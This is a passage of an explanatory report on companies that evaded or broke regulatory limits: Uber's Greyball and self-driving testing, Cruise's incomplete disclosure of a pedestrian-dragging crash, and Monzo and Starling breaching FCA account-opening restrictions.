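According to Isaac, Uber employees saw Greyball as a way to protect drivers from a corrupt system, in keeping with a company value called "Principled Confrontation". The drivers did need protection, since they faced large fines and the loss of their cars because of a decision Uber made in San Francisco. But Uber could have helped Portland drivers more honestly by paying their fines, as it did in Paris while it kept operating. This would have cost money, left a public record of each violation, and not prevented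 impoundments, but inspectors could still have done their jobs.

Besides protecting taxi owners, officers could penalise drivers who lacked proper insurance or broke public safety rules. Greyball blocked these checks as well as any that only kept competitors out, so even someone who thought the taxi rules were indefensible had reason to object to it.

There is also little sign that Uber needed Greyball to win. According to Willamette Week's *Uber vs. Portland Gets the Bloomberg Businessweek Feature Treatment*, Uber left Portland after 16 days because the city had sued, and returned after an extensive political campaign for which ten people registered as lobbyists. The deception may have spared some drivers a fine, but the law changed because of what Uber did openly.

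### Who could stop Kalanick

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, had little to fear from the board. In early 2016 it had eight voting seats. Kalanick held one as chief executive, and he and his allies controlled a special class of shares whose owners chose four others. That June, shareholders approved three more seats, all for Kalanick to fill. These details come from the *Verified Complaint* (2017) of Benchmark, a venture capital firm that held about 20 per cent of Uber's votes and had a partner on the board.

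Benchmark sued Kalanick in August 2017, alleging that he had won its consent to the three board seats by hiding serious misconduct. It believed that he had known about Greyball and kept it from the board. Kalanick called the suit a "public and personal attack" without merit, Fortune reported. Benchmark may well not have known about Greyball, but it almost certainly knew that Uber was opening in cities without permission, because newspapers had covered this for years. Benchmark's shares had gained enormously from that growth.

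The best-known investigation of Uber's management concerned its workplace, not Greyball. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and of how managers had failed to deal with it. The next day Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, led the team, which interviewed more than 200 people and made its recommendations that June.

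Several of the recommendations from Holder's team would have made something like Greyball harder to sustain. The team wanted more independent directors, an independent chair, and senior managers' pay to depend partly on ethical conduct. It wanted compliance staff to be able to take serious problems to the board's audit committee without going through Kalanick. It also told Uber to drop values that people had used to excuse bad behaviour, including "Always Be Hustlin'" and "Principled Confrontation". The board unanimously adopted every recommendation.

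A week after Uber published them, two venture capitalists took a letter to Kalanick's hotel in Chicago. In it, five investors demanded that he resign immediately, citing harassment, a lawsuit over self-driving technology and the Greyball investigation, among other things. The investors were Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity, which had also invested in Zenefits. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduced the text. The five held about 40 per cent of the votes, less than a majority, but Benchmark was also prepared to sue Kalanick for fraud and to join a public campaign for his removal. He resigned that evening.

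Axios' *Uber after Travis* noted that the investors risked losing future deals by removing a founder. But they acted two and a half years after Portland sued Uber, and only once a series of scandals had begun to threaten the company's value. In the letter, they still praised what Kalanick had built, and warned that Uber's operations and reputation would "continue to erode" without change.

In September 2017, after Kalanick had left, Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's minicab companies, refused to renew Uber's licence. TfL's *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited* lists four main reasons for finding the company not "fit and proper". Three concerned how Uber reported serious crimes and how its drivers obtained medical certificates and criminal record checks. The fourth was how Uber had explained Greyball. Because TfL objected to the explanation, the program damaged Uber's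 standing in London whether or not anyone had used it against inspectors there.

Uber appealed. In *First witness statement*, Elvidge (2018), Uber's London manager, accepted that the company had made mistakes and described changes to its policies and culture. TfL acknowledged improvements but refused a licence again in November 2019, though Uber could keep operating while it appealed again. TfL said in *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* that it would pay particular attention to whether managers had robust controls to prevent new versions of the app from putting passengers at risk.

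## Uber and Cruise: testing self-driving cars

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When the state stopped the tests, Uber took the cars to Arizona, where one of them killed a pedestrian in March 2018. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise met several of its regulators the next day but did not tell them about the dragging.

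Uber complained that taxi rules shielded taxi owners from competition. That complaint is much weaker against California's rules for testing self-driving cars, which protected people who had to share the road with cars still in development.

### Uber leaves California

California adopted its first rules on testing automated vehicles in September 2014, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents to find their causes and does not decide who is legally at fault. The rules required a company to have a permit even if a human operator sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. To get one, the company had to train its operators and test its cars in controlled conditions. It also had to report crashes and tell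 the state each year how often the automated system had disengaged.

Uber launched its San Francisco tests on 14 December 2016 without applying for a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop the same day, and Uber refused. State law defined autonomous technology as technology that could drive without human control or monitoring. Uber said the law did not cover its cars because they needed a person to monitor them constantly. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber shipped them to Arizona the next day, and Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them.

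Uber's reading of the definition was not absurd, but under it almost no cars would have needed the permit for testing with an operator. About twenty other companies already had that permit, which cost $150, and Uber got one in March 2017. Uber had at least defied the state openly, unlike when it used Greyball, and the state was able to respond within a week.

Arizona's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside a self-driving car, could direct its movement if necessary. Developers did not have to apply to the state or show it a safety plan. By testing there, Uber lawfully avoided California's requirements, and its tests depended almost entirely on its own controls for safety.

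### The last 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. A modified Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 44 miles per hour. Uber's software had been driving it for 19 minutes, with one operator behind the wheel.

The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. By default, it did not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross, but it could predict this from the person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

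It never classified Herzberg as one. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded its record of where she had been. A single position gives no speed or direction, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking into the car's path. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
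| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still; a moment later, a bicycle travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
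| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had deliberately programmed the one-second delay. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than about 0.7 g (seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity). During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no warning that the delay had begun.

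After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Uber added the delay to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. But the delay was safe only if the operator was paying attention. After the crash, Uber removed it and reported no increase in false alarms. By then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the car would have behaved as well at 45 mph.

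### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber set this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, trying 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, offered better evidence by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The compatibility problems were real, but Uber and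 Volvo had solved both by December 2018, nine months after the crash. Uber could have solved them before it put the cars on public roads.

Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. That person now sometimes had to look away from the road, and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or notice them using a phone.

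Supervisors could have used the camera in each car to check on operators, but they rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber was supposed to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. That operator had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

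Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people, but none of them had the full-time job of assessing the combined effect of these changes. The division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. The division required drug tests before hiring and after a crash, but the Tempe operator took neither. The missed tests show how loosely the division enforced its own rules, although drugs played no part in the operator's conduct.

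In the week after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's self-driving division was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year and was preparing for a visit from Uber's new chief executive. This makes schedule pressure plausible, but it does not show that a deadline led to the delay in braking or the decision to switch off Volvo's system. The NTSB's report does not document a deadline that made Uber compromise safety. The closest evidence in it is Uber's explanation that it used one operator per car so that it could run more test vehicles.

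### The operator, the company and the state

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The operator told investigators that the distraction was Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no use at that point.

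An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid hitting her. The NTSB therefore named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by methamphetamine.

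This ranking makes the operator's conduct look more separate from Uber's than it was. The operator broke a clear rule and bears responsibility for that. But people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators had established this long before 2018. Paying attention gets harder as the machine gets better, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In California, Uber had argued that it needed no permit because its cars required constant human monitoring. In Arizona, it cut the number of people monitoring each car from two to one and rarely checked whether that person was watching.

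In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, but the car's operator was charged with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but Arizona did not change its rules for other companies, which in November 2019 could still test cars there exactly as Uber had. That December, the NTSB (2019) wrote to Ducey, urging him to make developers submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before the state issued a permit.

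Federal oversight was weak too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, had none for automated driving, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's braking. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them or judge whether they were adequate. Only 16 companies had submitted one by late 2019, while 62 held testing permits in California. Even under California's rules, critics pointed out, a company could improve its annual disengagement figures by letting the software keep driving in situations where a more cautious system would hand over control.

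Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It put two people in each car, installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, and set up a safety department independent of the development team. The NTSB considered these substantial improvements. Uber expected building a full safety management system to take until 2024, but sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020.

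### Cruise and its owner

Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. In 2023 GM owned about 79 per cent of it. This limits what the case can show about venture capital, because a carmaker, unlike a venture fund, has no deadline for selling its stake. However, Cruise operated largely independently of GM, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

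Cruise was also under pressure to grow. GM had told investors Cruise could bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise had started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and had plans or permits for Phoenix and Austin. It was also exploring Nashville, Japan and Dubai. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Later that month the DMV told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet while it investigated recent crashes. Cruise's executives were due to meet the head of the DMV on 3 October to discuss expanding again.

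At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman entered a crosswalk against a red light. A Nissan with a human driver hit her, threw her in front of a Cruise taxi and drove away. The taxi, which had nobody inside, braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling over. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph before stopping again.

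Early news reports blamed Cruise for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman, and they concentrated on correcting the story. The video ended before the Cruise car dragged her.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer messaged colleagues that the taxi appeared to have moved with her underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where staff discussed this. At 6:28 staff received a 45-second video of the dragging. Senior leaders then decided not to change the company's public statement, and well into the afternoon the press team was still telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting her.

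### What the regulators heard

Cruise planned to show officials the full video and answer their questions. In notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a company lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". Staff drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about the dragging, but did not plan to bring it up themselves. The engineer who played the video was working from home with a poor internet connection.

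| Who Cruise told about the accident on 3 October | What they saw that day | Did they learn of the dragging from Cruise staff? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Video that kept freezing or going blank; Cruise sent a full copy that afternoon | No |
| DMV | Disputed; Cruise uploaded a full copy on 13 October | No |
| CPUC | No video; Cruise sent a full copy on 19 October | No |
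| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, several times, without problems | Yes, after officials noticed the movement and asked |

Cruise saw the city's transport agency as an opponent, and some staff had worried about showing it the video. Yet Cruise's meeting with the agency was the only one that day where officials clearly understood what had happened.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the agency requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging. Two lawyers received the draft, including the one who had called the dragging the biggest issue, but neither added it. A week later, the paralegal filed a second report, writing that there was nothing new. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report, on 3 November,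 after GM urged it to.

At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, Cruise engineers and safety staff asked senior leaders whether to ground the taxi fleet until they had a software fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided the evidence did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning a very rare combination of circumstances. His description had some basis, since Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles and had never injured a pedestrian before. But regulators who did not know about the dragging could not judge for themselves whether the taxis should keep running.

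### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. One executive had described the company that night as "under siege". Nobody took charge of giving each regulator the same facts, and some staff who briefed officials had not seen the full video.

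The strongest evidence for this conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting and showed it to three city departments that afternoon. A company trying to hide the dragging would have had little reason to do either. In messages from before the NHTSA meeting, staff also chose the full version so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything.

The evidence about Cruise's conduct after the meetings is less favourable. One of the lawyers at the NHTSA meeting wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before the taxi moved again. Other employees recalled a colleague saying that Cruise was lucky the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief after the meeting did not prove an earlier plan to deceive. This is fair, but staff who knew that officials had missed the dragging could have phoned them that afternoon. Cruise left some of its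 regulators with a false picture for days, whether or not it had intended to mislead them that morning.

The review was limited because Cruise and GM were Quinn Emanuel's clients and the firm did not interview any regulators. DMV officials maintained that the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped. A forensic examination of the engineer's computer did not establish which version he had played. The CPUC's analyst swore that Cruise had never offered to show a video, while a Cruise employee said he had offered and she had declined. Internal messages written before the dispute support the employee.

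Federal prosecutors later charged Cruise with submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted this in November 2024 and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant prosecutors would drop the charge if the company met their conditions. The admission is hard to reconcile with the explanation that bad internet and poor coordination were the only problems. But it concerned the report to NHTSA, so it does not prove that staff lied at the DMV meeting.

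### Suspension and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It gave two reasons: the taxi's behaviour suggested that other taxis might also respond unsafely to an injured pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. The department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Vogt called the head of the DMV that morning to ask for another way to resolve the matter, without success.

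Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision. Vogt resigned in November. In December the company removed much of its remaining senior leadership and cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

Cruise's fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 in January 2024 and eventually paid $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. With the criminal fine, the total came to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits, and with them its business in San Francisco, hurt Cruise far more.

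In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and moved the work into its own driver-assistance programme. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the accident was probably not the only reason. But by then Cruise had gone more than a year without carrying a paying passenger in a driverless car.

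## Monzo and Starling: breaking limits agreed with the regulator

California stopped Cruise's driverless taxis altogether. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks' defences against financial crime, took a milder step with two app-based banks, Monzo and Starling, letting each keep opening accounts as long as it turned away high-risk customers. Both banks formally accepted this limit, and both broke it tens of thousands of times. The main evidence is the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) on Monzo and its *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling, both issued after the banks agreed to settle.

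### What a bank has to know about its customers

Criminals launder money by using bank accounts to make illegal earnings look legitimate. To make this harder, British law requires banks to confirm who each customer is, find out what the account is for and assess the risk the customer presents. Banks must then monitor the account for payments that look unusual for that customer. They must also make extra checks on riskier customers, including people with links to certain countries and "politically exposed persons", whose prominent public positions may expose them to bribery.

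Each check depends on the ones before it. A payment of £20,000 may be ordinary for a builder and very odd for a student, and a bank that never asked about the customer's job can't tell the difference.

App-based banks have no branches and compete partly on how quickly someone can open an account on a phone. The FCA praised their technology for verifying identity, but a national risk assessment warned in December 2020 that the speed might also attract criminals. In 2021 the FCA reviewed six of these banks, including Monzo and Starling, and found that most did not collect details of customers' income and occupation, so thin checks were common among their competitors too.

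### Monzo's quick sign-up

Monzo received full permission to operate as a bank in April 2017. It had 590,000 customers in February 2018 and 5.8 million four years later, while its annual revenue rose from £2.7 million to £154 million.

The FCA inspected Monzo's controls in November 2017. The next month, it wrote to the bank that there was little sign of Monzo trying to understand how new customers meant to use their accounts. It asked how Monzo could get meaningful results from monitoring their payments without that information. It had also seen evidence that customers could make payments before Monzo had finished its checks on them. Monzo replied in January 2018 that its board had seen the letter and that the bank would reconsider what it asked new customers. It maintained that it already checked everyone before they could make payments.

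Monzo wanted as little "friction" as possible when people signed up. For most of the period from October 2018 to August 2020, a new personal customer only had to send a photograph of an identity document and a selfie video. Monzo then gave them a default rating of "No Identified Risk" and relied mainly on monitoring their payments. An internal review had given this approach some support by concluding that customers' behaviour was a better sign of crime than checks at sign-up, but it drew some of its findings from small samples and recommended more work on them.

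The monitoring was also too weak for Monzo to rely on it so heavily. In the first half of 2019, 45 per cent of alerts about suspicious payments ended up as "undecided". An outside expert later re-examined 30 alerts that Monzo's staff had not taken further, and disagreed with the outcome of 14.

In early 2019 Monzo stopped requiring new customers to pass an address check. About 20 per cent of its existing customers had failed the check, and Monzo concluded that failure was not a reliable sign of criminality. But among customers it considered higher risk, 47 per cent had failed. On those figures, a customer who failed was more than twice as likely as the average customer to be higher risk. If 1 in 100 of all customers were higher risk, then between 2 and 3 in 100 of those who failed would be. Monzo was right that failing the check proved little about any one person, but it was a good reason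 to ask for more evidence.

The official guidance did not require an address check, but Monzo's policy was to serve only people living in the UK, and it now had no dependable way to tell whether customers lived there. Some customers gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. Some opened an account with a British address and soon ordered a replacement card to an address abroad. For most of this time Monzo advertised on its website that it did not check addresses. In May 2020 it told the FCA that it doubted whether all its customers were in the UK.

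Monzo was also slow to use information that other companies already had. In August 2018 it checked a random sample of 69,685 customers against the records of Cifas, a service through which companies share information about suspected fraud. Nearly 9 per cent matched, which Cifas considered a high rate. Monzo's board did not approve joining the service until March 2020, and the checks began that July.

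Monzo's own staff repeatedly raised the problem that the FCA had identified in 2017. In December 2018 a compliance report pointed out that the bank collected no information about new customers' jobs or how they planned to use their accounts. Another report, in 2019, called this a "regulatory breach". Monzo still did not start asking for this information before August 2020.

For most of this period Monzo had no permanent money laundering reporting officer, the person responsible for overseeing these controls. The last one left in October 2018, and other senior staff filled in until April 2020. The FCA did not blame any particular failure on the vacancy. The officer's department still noticed the missing information and raised it as a "particular concern" in a 2019 report, but the interim arrangement may have made it harder to get the problem fixed.

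### How a VREQ works

In August 2020 the FCA required Monzo to appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert who reviews a company's controls and reports on them to the regulator. Repairing the controls would take years, and in the meantime the FCA wanted to keep out the customers most likely to cause harm. Monzo applied for a voluntary requirement, or VREQ, at the FCA's request.

A VREQ is called voluntary because the company applies for it, but the FCA can also impose limits without consent, so its requests are difficult to refuse. The FCA attaches the VREQ to the company's legal permission to do business and can fine the company for breaking it. The company has to comply from the first day until the FCA changes or cancels the requirement.

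A VREQ has more legal force than the limits that AI developers set for themselves, but like those limits, it depends in practice on the company's honesty and competence, because the company builds and tests the controls. The FCA acknowledged that it generally relies on companies to make sure they are complying, and that breaches are likely to go undetected if they don't.

Monzo's VREQ took effect on 5 August 2020 and barred it from opening accounts for high-risk customers, whether new or existing. Since Monzo had no clear definition of "high-risk", the VREQ supplied one in 19 parts. The definition included people who gave certain addresses and people who applied on a device already linked to at least two other customers. In some cases Monzo could still open the account if it first took extra steps and recorded its reasons.

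Monzo had to turn all of this into sign-up software and instructions for staff. A limit on the total number of new customers, such as the one Germany later imposed on the app-based bank N26, is much easier to program and check, but it also keeps out harmless customers.

### What Monzo let through

Monzo reported its first breach of the VREQ in February 2021. It told the FCA that it had found no systemic problem and was confident in its controls. After more breaches, it promised in June to carry out a full review of those controls. The review found further problems, most of which had led to more breaches. Monzo gave the FCA the results on 6 September 2021, 13 months after the VREQ came into force.

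Some of the gaps were basic. Monzo had not applied the new controls to people already partway through an application on 5 August. It had accepted some of the addresses and devices that the VREQ ruled out, and opened business accounts without properly assessing the risks of the customer's industry. Staff also made mistakes when applying the controls by hand.

The FCA gives two sets of figures for the period up to June 2022, and it is easy to confuse them:

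| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 33,039 accounts | All accounts that Monzo opened in breach of the VREQ |
| 26,325 of these | Accounts for high-risk customers |
| The other 6,714 | Accounts opened without the required extra steps or records |
| 167,444 accounts | Accounts connected with occasions when Monzo skipped some VREQ checks or ran them on incorrect information |
| 34,262 customers | Monzo's estimate of how many high-risk customers it may have taken on as a result of those occasions |

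Monzo opened 26,325 accounts for high-risk customers in breach of the VREQ. The figure of 34,262 is an estimate of people, based on the checks that Monzo missed. Most of the 167,444 accounts apparently belonged to customers who would have passed the checks. The two figures should not be added, because some of the missed checks also caused breaches already in the first figure, and the size of the overlap is unknown. The lower figure is the safer measure of confirmed breaches, but the FCA used the higher one in its press statement, saying that Monzo had signed up "over 34,000 high-risk customers".

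### Starling repeats the failure

Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In November 2018 its internal auditors found several significant gaps in its controls against financial crime and recommended closing them within a year where practical. When the FCA examined the bank in late 2020, it concluded that Starling had not adequately reported these findings to its board or to the regulator.

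Starling's VREQ was similar to Monzo's, with 20 definitions of riskier customers and six associated requirements. It began on 17 September 2021, eleven days after Monzo had given the FCA the results of its review, so the FCA already knew that a bank could accept such a limit and fail to apply it. Yet the FCA describes no test of Starling's new controls before the bank itself found a fault ten months later.

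On 21 July 2022 Starling discovered that one control had not been updating correctly. It should have stopped people from opening new accounts if the bank had closed their old ones because of concerns about financial crime, but 294 of them had done so. Banks had previously reported 161 of these people to the authorities as suspicious. Starling fixed the control within a day, but did not tell the FCA until 24 August.

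Starling's compliance staff then began checking the rest of the VREQ. By November they had found another 309 accounts opened in breach, and by December thousands. In all, Starling had opened 54,359 such accounts for 49,183 high or higher-risk customers.

In January 2023, Starling started testing its compliance daily, and by the end of May it had automated the tests. Breaches fell sharply, but Starling could not report a month with no high-risk customers taken on in breach until April 2024, more than two and a half years after the VREQ began. The bank could probably have caught many of the breaches much earlier, since some were the same mistake repeated.

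### Checking 39 names out of 3,088

In January 2023 Starling also discovered a fault in how it checked customers against Britain's list of people under financial sanctions. Since July 2017, its software had compared individual customers only with people on the list who were UK citizens or residents, who made up 39 of the 3,088 names.

The software had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers for seven months, which suggested that it was broken. Any system that compares millions of names with thousands of others should flag many innocent people with similar names. After Starling corrected the settings and checked its 3.5 million customers again in February, it got about 48,000 alerts. Until then, Starling had not regularly reported the number of alerts, and it had no record of anyone ever testing the system.

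At least one person under sanctions had opened an account with Starling. The bank had also been checking payments with a tool designed for checking customers, and had not checked some international payments at all. It later reviewed almost four million payments and reported possible sanctions breaches to the authorities.

The FCA attributed the gap in customer checks to a "system misconfiguration", but Starling had been on notice for nearly two years. In March 2021 the regulator had told Starling that the bank was checking customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain without the authorities noticing, and had given little explanation. In February 2022 the FCA reminded thousands of companies, including Starling, to check customers against the latest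 full sanctions list. The original setting may have been a mistake, but Starling's failure to change it after March 2021 is much harder to excuse.

### Who was responsible for the limit

After the FCA intervened, each bank hired an outside firm to find out why it had broken its VREQ. Monzo's, a law firm, reported in early 2022, and Starling's, a consultancy, reported in September 2023. The two firms found many of the same causes.

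Starling's senior managers had different ideas about which of them was responsible for the VREQ, so no single person had enough authority and oversight to make sure it worked. As a group, they lacked experience of preventing money laundering and handling major regulatory changes, and did not appreciate how serious a breach would be. The team that should have advised them was understaffed. At Monzo, too, it was sometimes unclear who was accountable for which parts of its VREQ.

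Starling's engineers had to change the bank's software to apply the VREQ, but nobody told them it existed. Engineers who get an unexplained request to block certain applicants may treat it as an ordinary feature that can launch with a few gaps and be fixed later. If they know that every account wrongly opened breaks a legal requirement, they have more reason to ask about unusual cases, such as the half-finished applications that Monzo missed.

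At Monzo, some of the people who tested the controls did not realise that the controls had to satisfy the VREQ. Their tests could show that the software did what its designers intended, but not that the designers had understood the requirement. Monzo had also interpreted unclear provisions itself instead of asking the FCA what they meant.

Monzo's law firm blamed part of the trouble on haste. It said the bank had introduced the controls very quickly, with few specialists available, and should have discussed with its staff and the FCA what was achievable in the time. Haste is a reasonable explanation for mistakes in August 2020, but a much weaker one for mistakes that Monzo had still not found a year later.

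Starling had no formal programme for monitoring its compliance with the VREQ, and its internal auditors did not know about it until late 2022. Different committees received different information, which left the board little it could question. The board needed to know whether the VREQ was working, but some of what managers reported was about getting it reduced or removed. The board could have asked for the information it needed, but it had also been poorly informed about the 2018 audit, so it may not have known how worried it should be.

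### Neglect or evasion

The FCA concluded that both banks had committed their breaches "negligently or inadvertently". Its penalty policy allows it to treat deliberate or reckless breaches as more serious. Both documents resulted from settlements, so they should be read with some caution, but the facts about the VREQs mostly support the FCA's conclusion. The FCA describes nothing like Zenefits' macro or Uber's Greyball at either bank, and some engineers had never heard of the limit, so they were very unlikely to be trying to evade it.

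The banks also gained little directly. The prohibited customers made up less than 1.5 per cent of Starling's customers, and the FCA put the bank's income from them at £900,000, or about £18 each. The FCA identified no direct financial benefit for Monzo. Deliberately breaking a legal limit for so little would have made poor business sense. The banks may have gained more by saving engineers' time and keeping sign-up quick for everyone else, but that would explain neglect as well as it would explain a deliberate breach.

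Monzo's conduct before the VREQ looks more deliberate. The regulator had told it in 2017 that it knew too little about its customers, and its own compliance staff had called this a regulatory breach in 2019. Monzo still went on opening accounts in the same way, though it didn't hide its approach and even advertised part of it.

The FCA wrote that Monzo's controls "did not keep pace" with its expansion, the same phrase the SEC had used about Zenefits. This is only partly true of Monzo, because the gap already existed in 2017, when it had a small fraction of the customers it would have by 2022. Growth made the gap more dangerous, and Monzo was probably more reluctant to close it because it wanted to grow.

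### Fines and repairs

The FCA fined Starling £29 million in September 2024 and Monzo £21.1 million in July 2025. Both figures include a 30 per cent discount for settling early.

The FCA's usual method for setting a penalty starts from the revenue connected with a breach, which proved to be a weakness when it was applied to Monzo's VREQ breaches. Monzo had earned only about £4.5 million from the accounts concerned, so the method produced a penalty of £805,250. The FCA added £10 million because it thought companies might otherwise decide that growth was worth the risk of breaking such a limit, especially as they were unlikely to be caught. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow interpreted the increase as a warning to other companies about how seriously the FCA takes VREQs.

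Both banks cooperated fully with the investigations. Starling Bank (2024) apologised, accepted the findings and pointed out that it had identified the VREQ breaches and "proactively communicated" them to the regulator. The bank deserves some credit, since the FCA had not found the breaches. But it had waited more than a month to report the first one, and the FCA told the bank it was disappointed by the delay.

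Monzo hired many more financial crime staff. It reviewed 217,000 customers who showed particular signs of risk and closed the accounts of 44,163, just under 1 per cent of all its customers. The FCA lifted the last of its restrictions in February 2025. When the FCA fined Monzo that July, chief executive TS Anil said the findings concerned "a historical period that ended three years ago" (Fortune, 2025). This was true of the breaches, but Monzo had finished carrying out the skilled person's recommendations only eight months before the fine.

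Starling appointed a new chief executive, Raman Bhatia, in 2024. According to Starling Bank's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025), its operating expenses, excluding the fine and a provision for some pandemic loans, rose by 21 per cent that year, partly because it spent more on managing risk. By then the VREQ had begun to seriously restrict the bank. Starling (2026) acknowledged that regulatory restrictions had slowed the growth of its British customer base, and Bhatia said they had led it to stop actively advertising in the UK.

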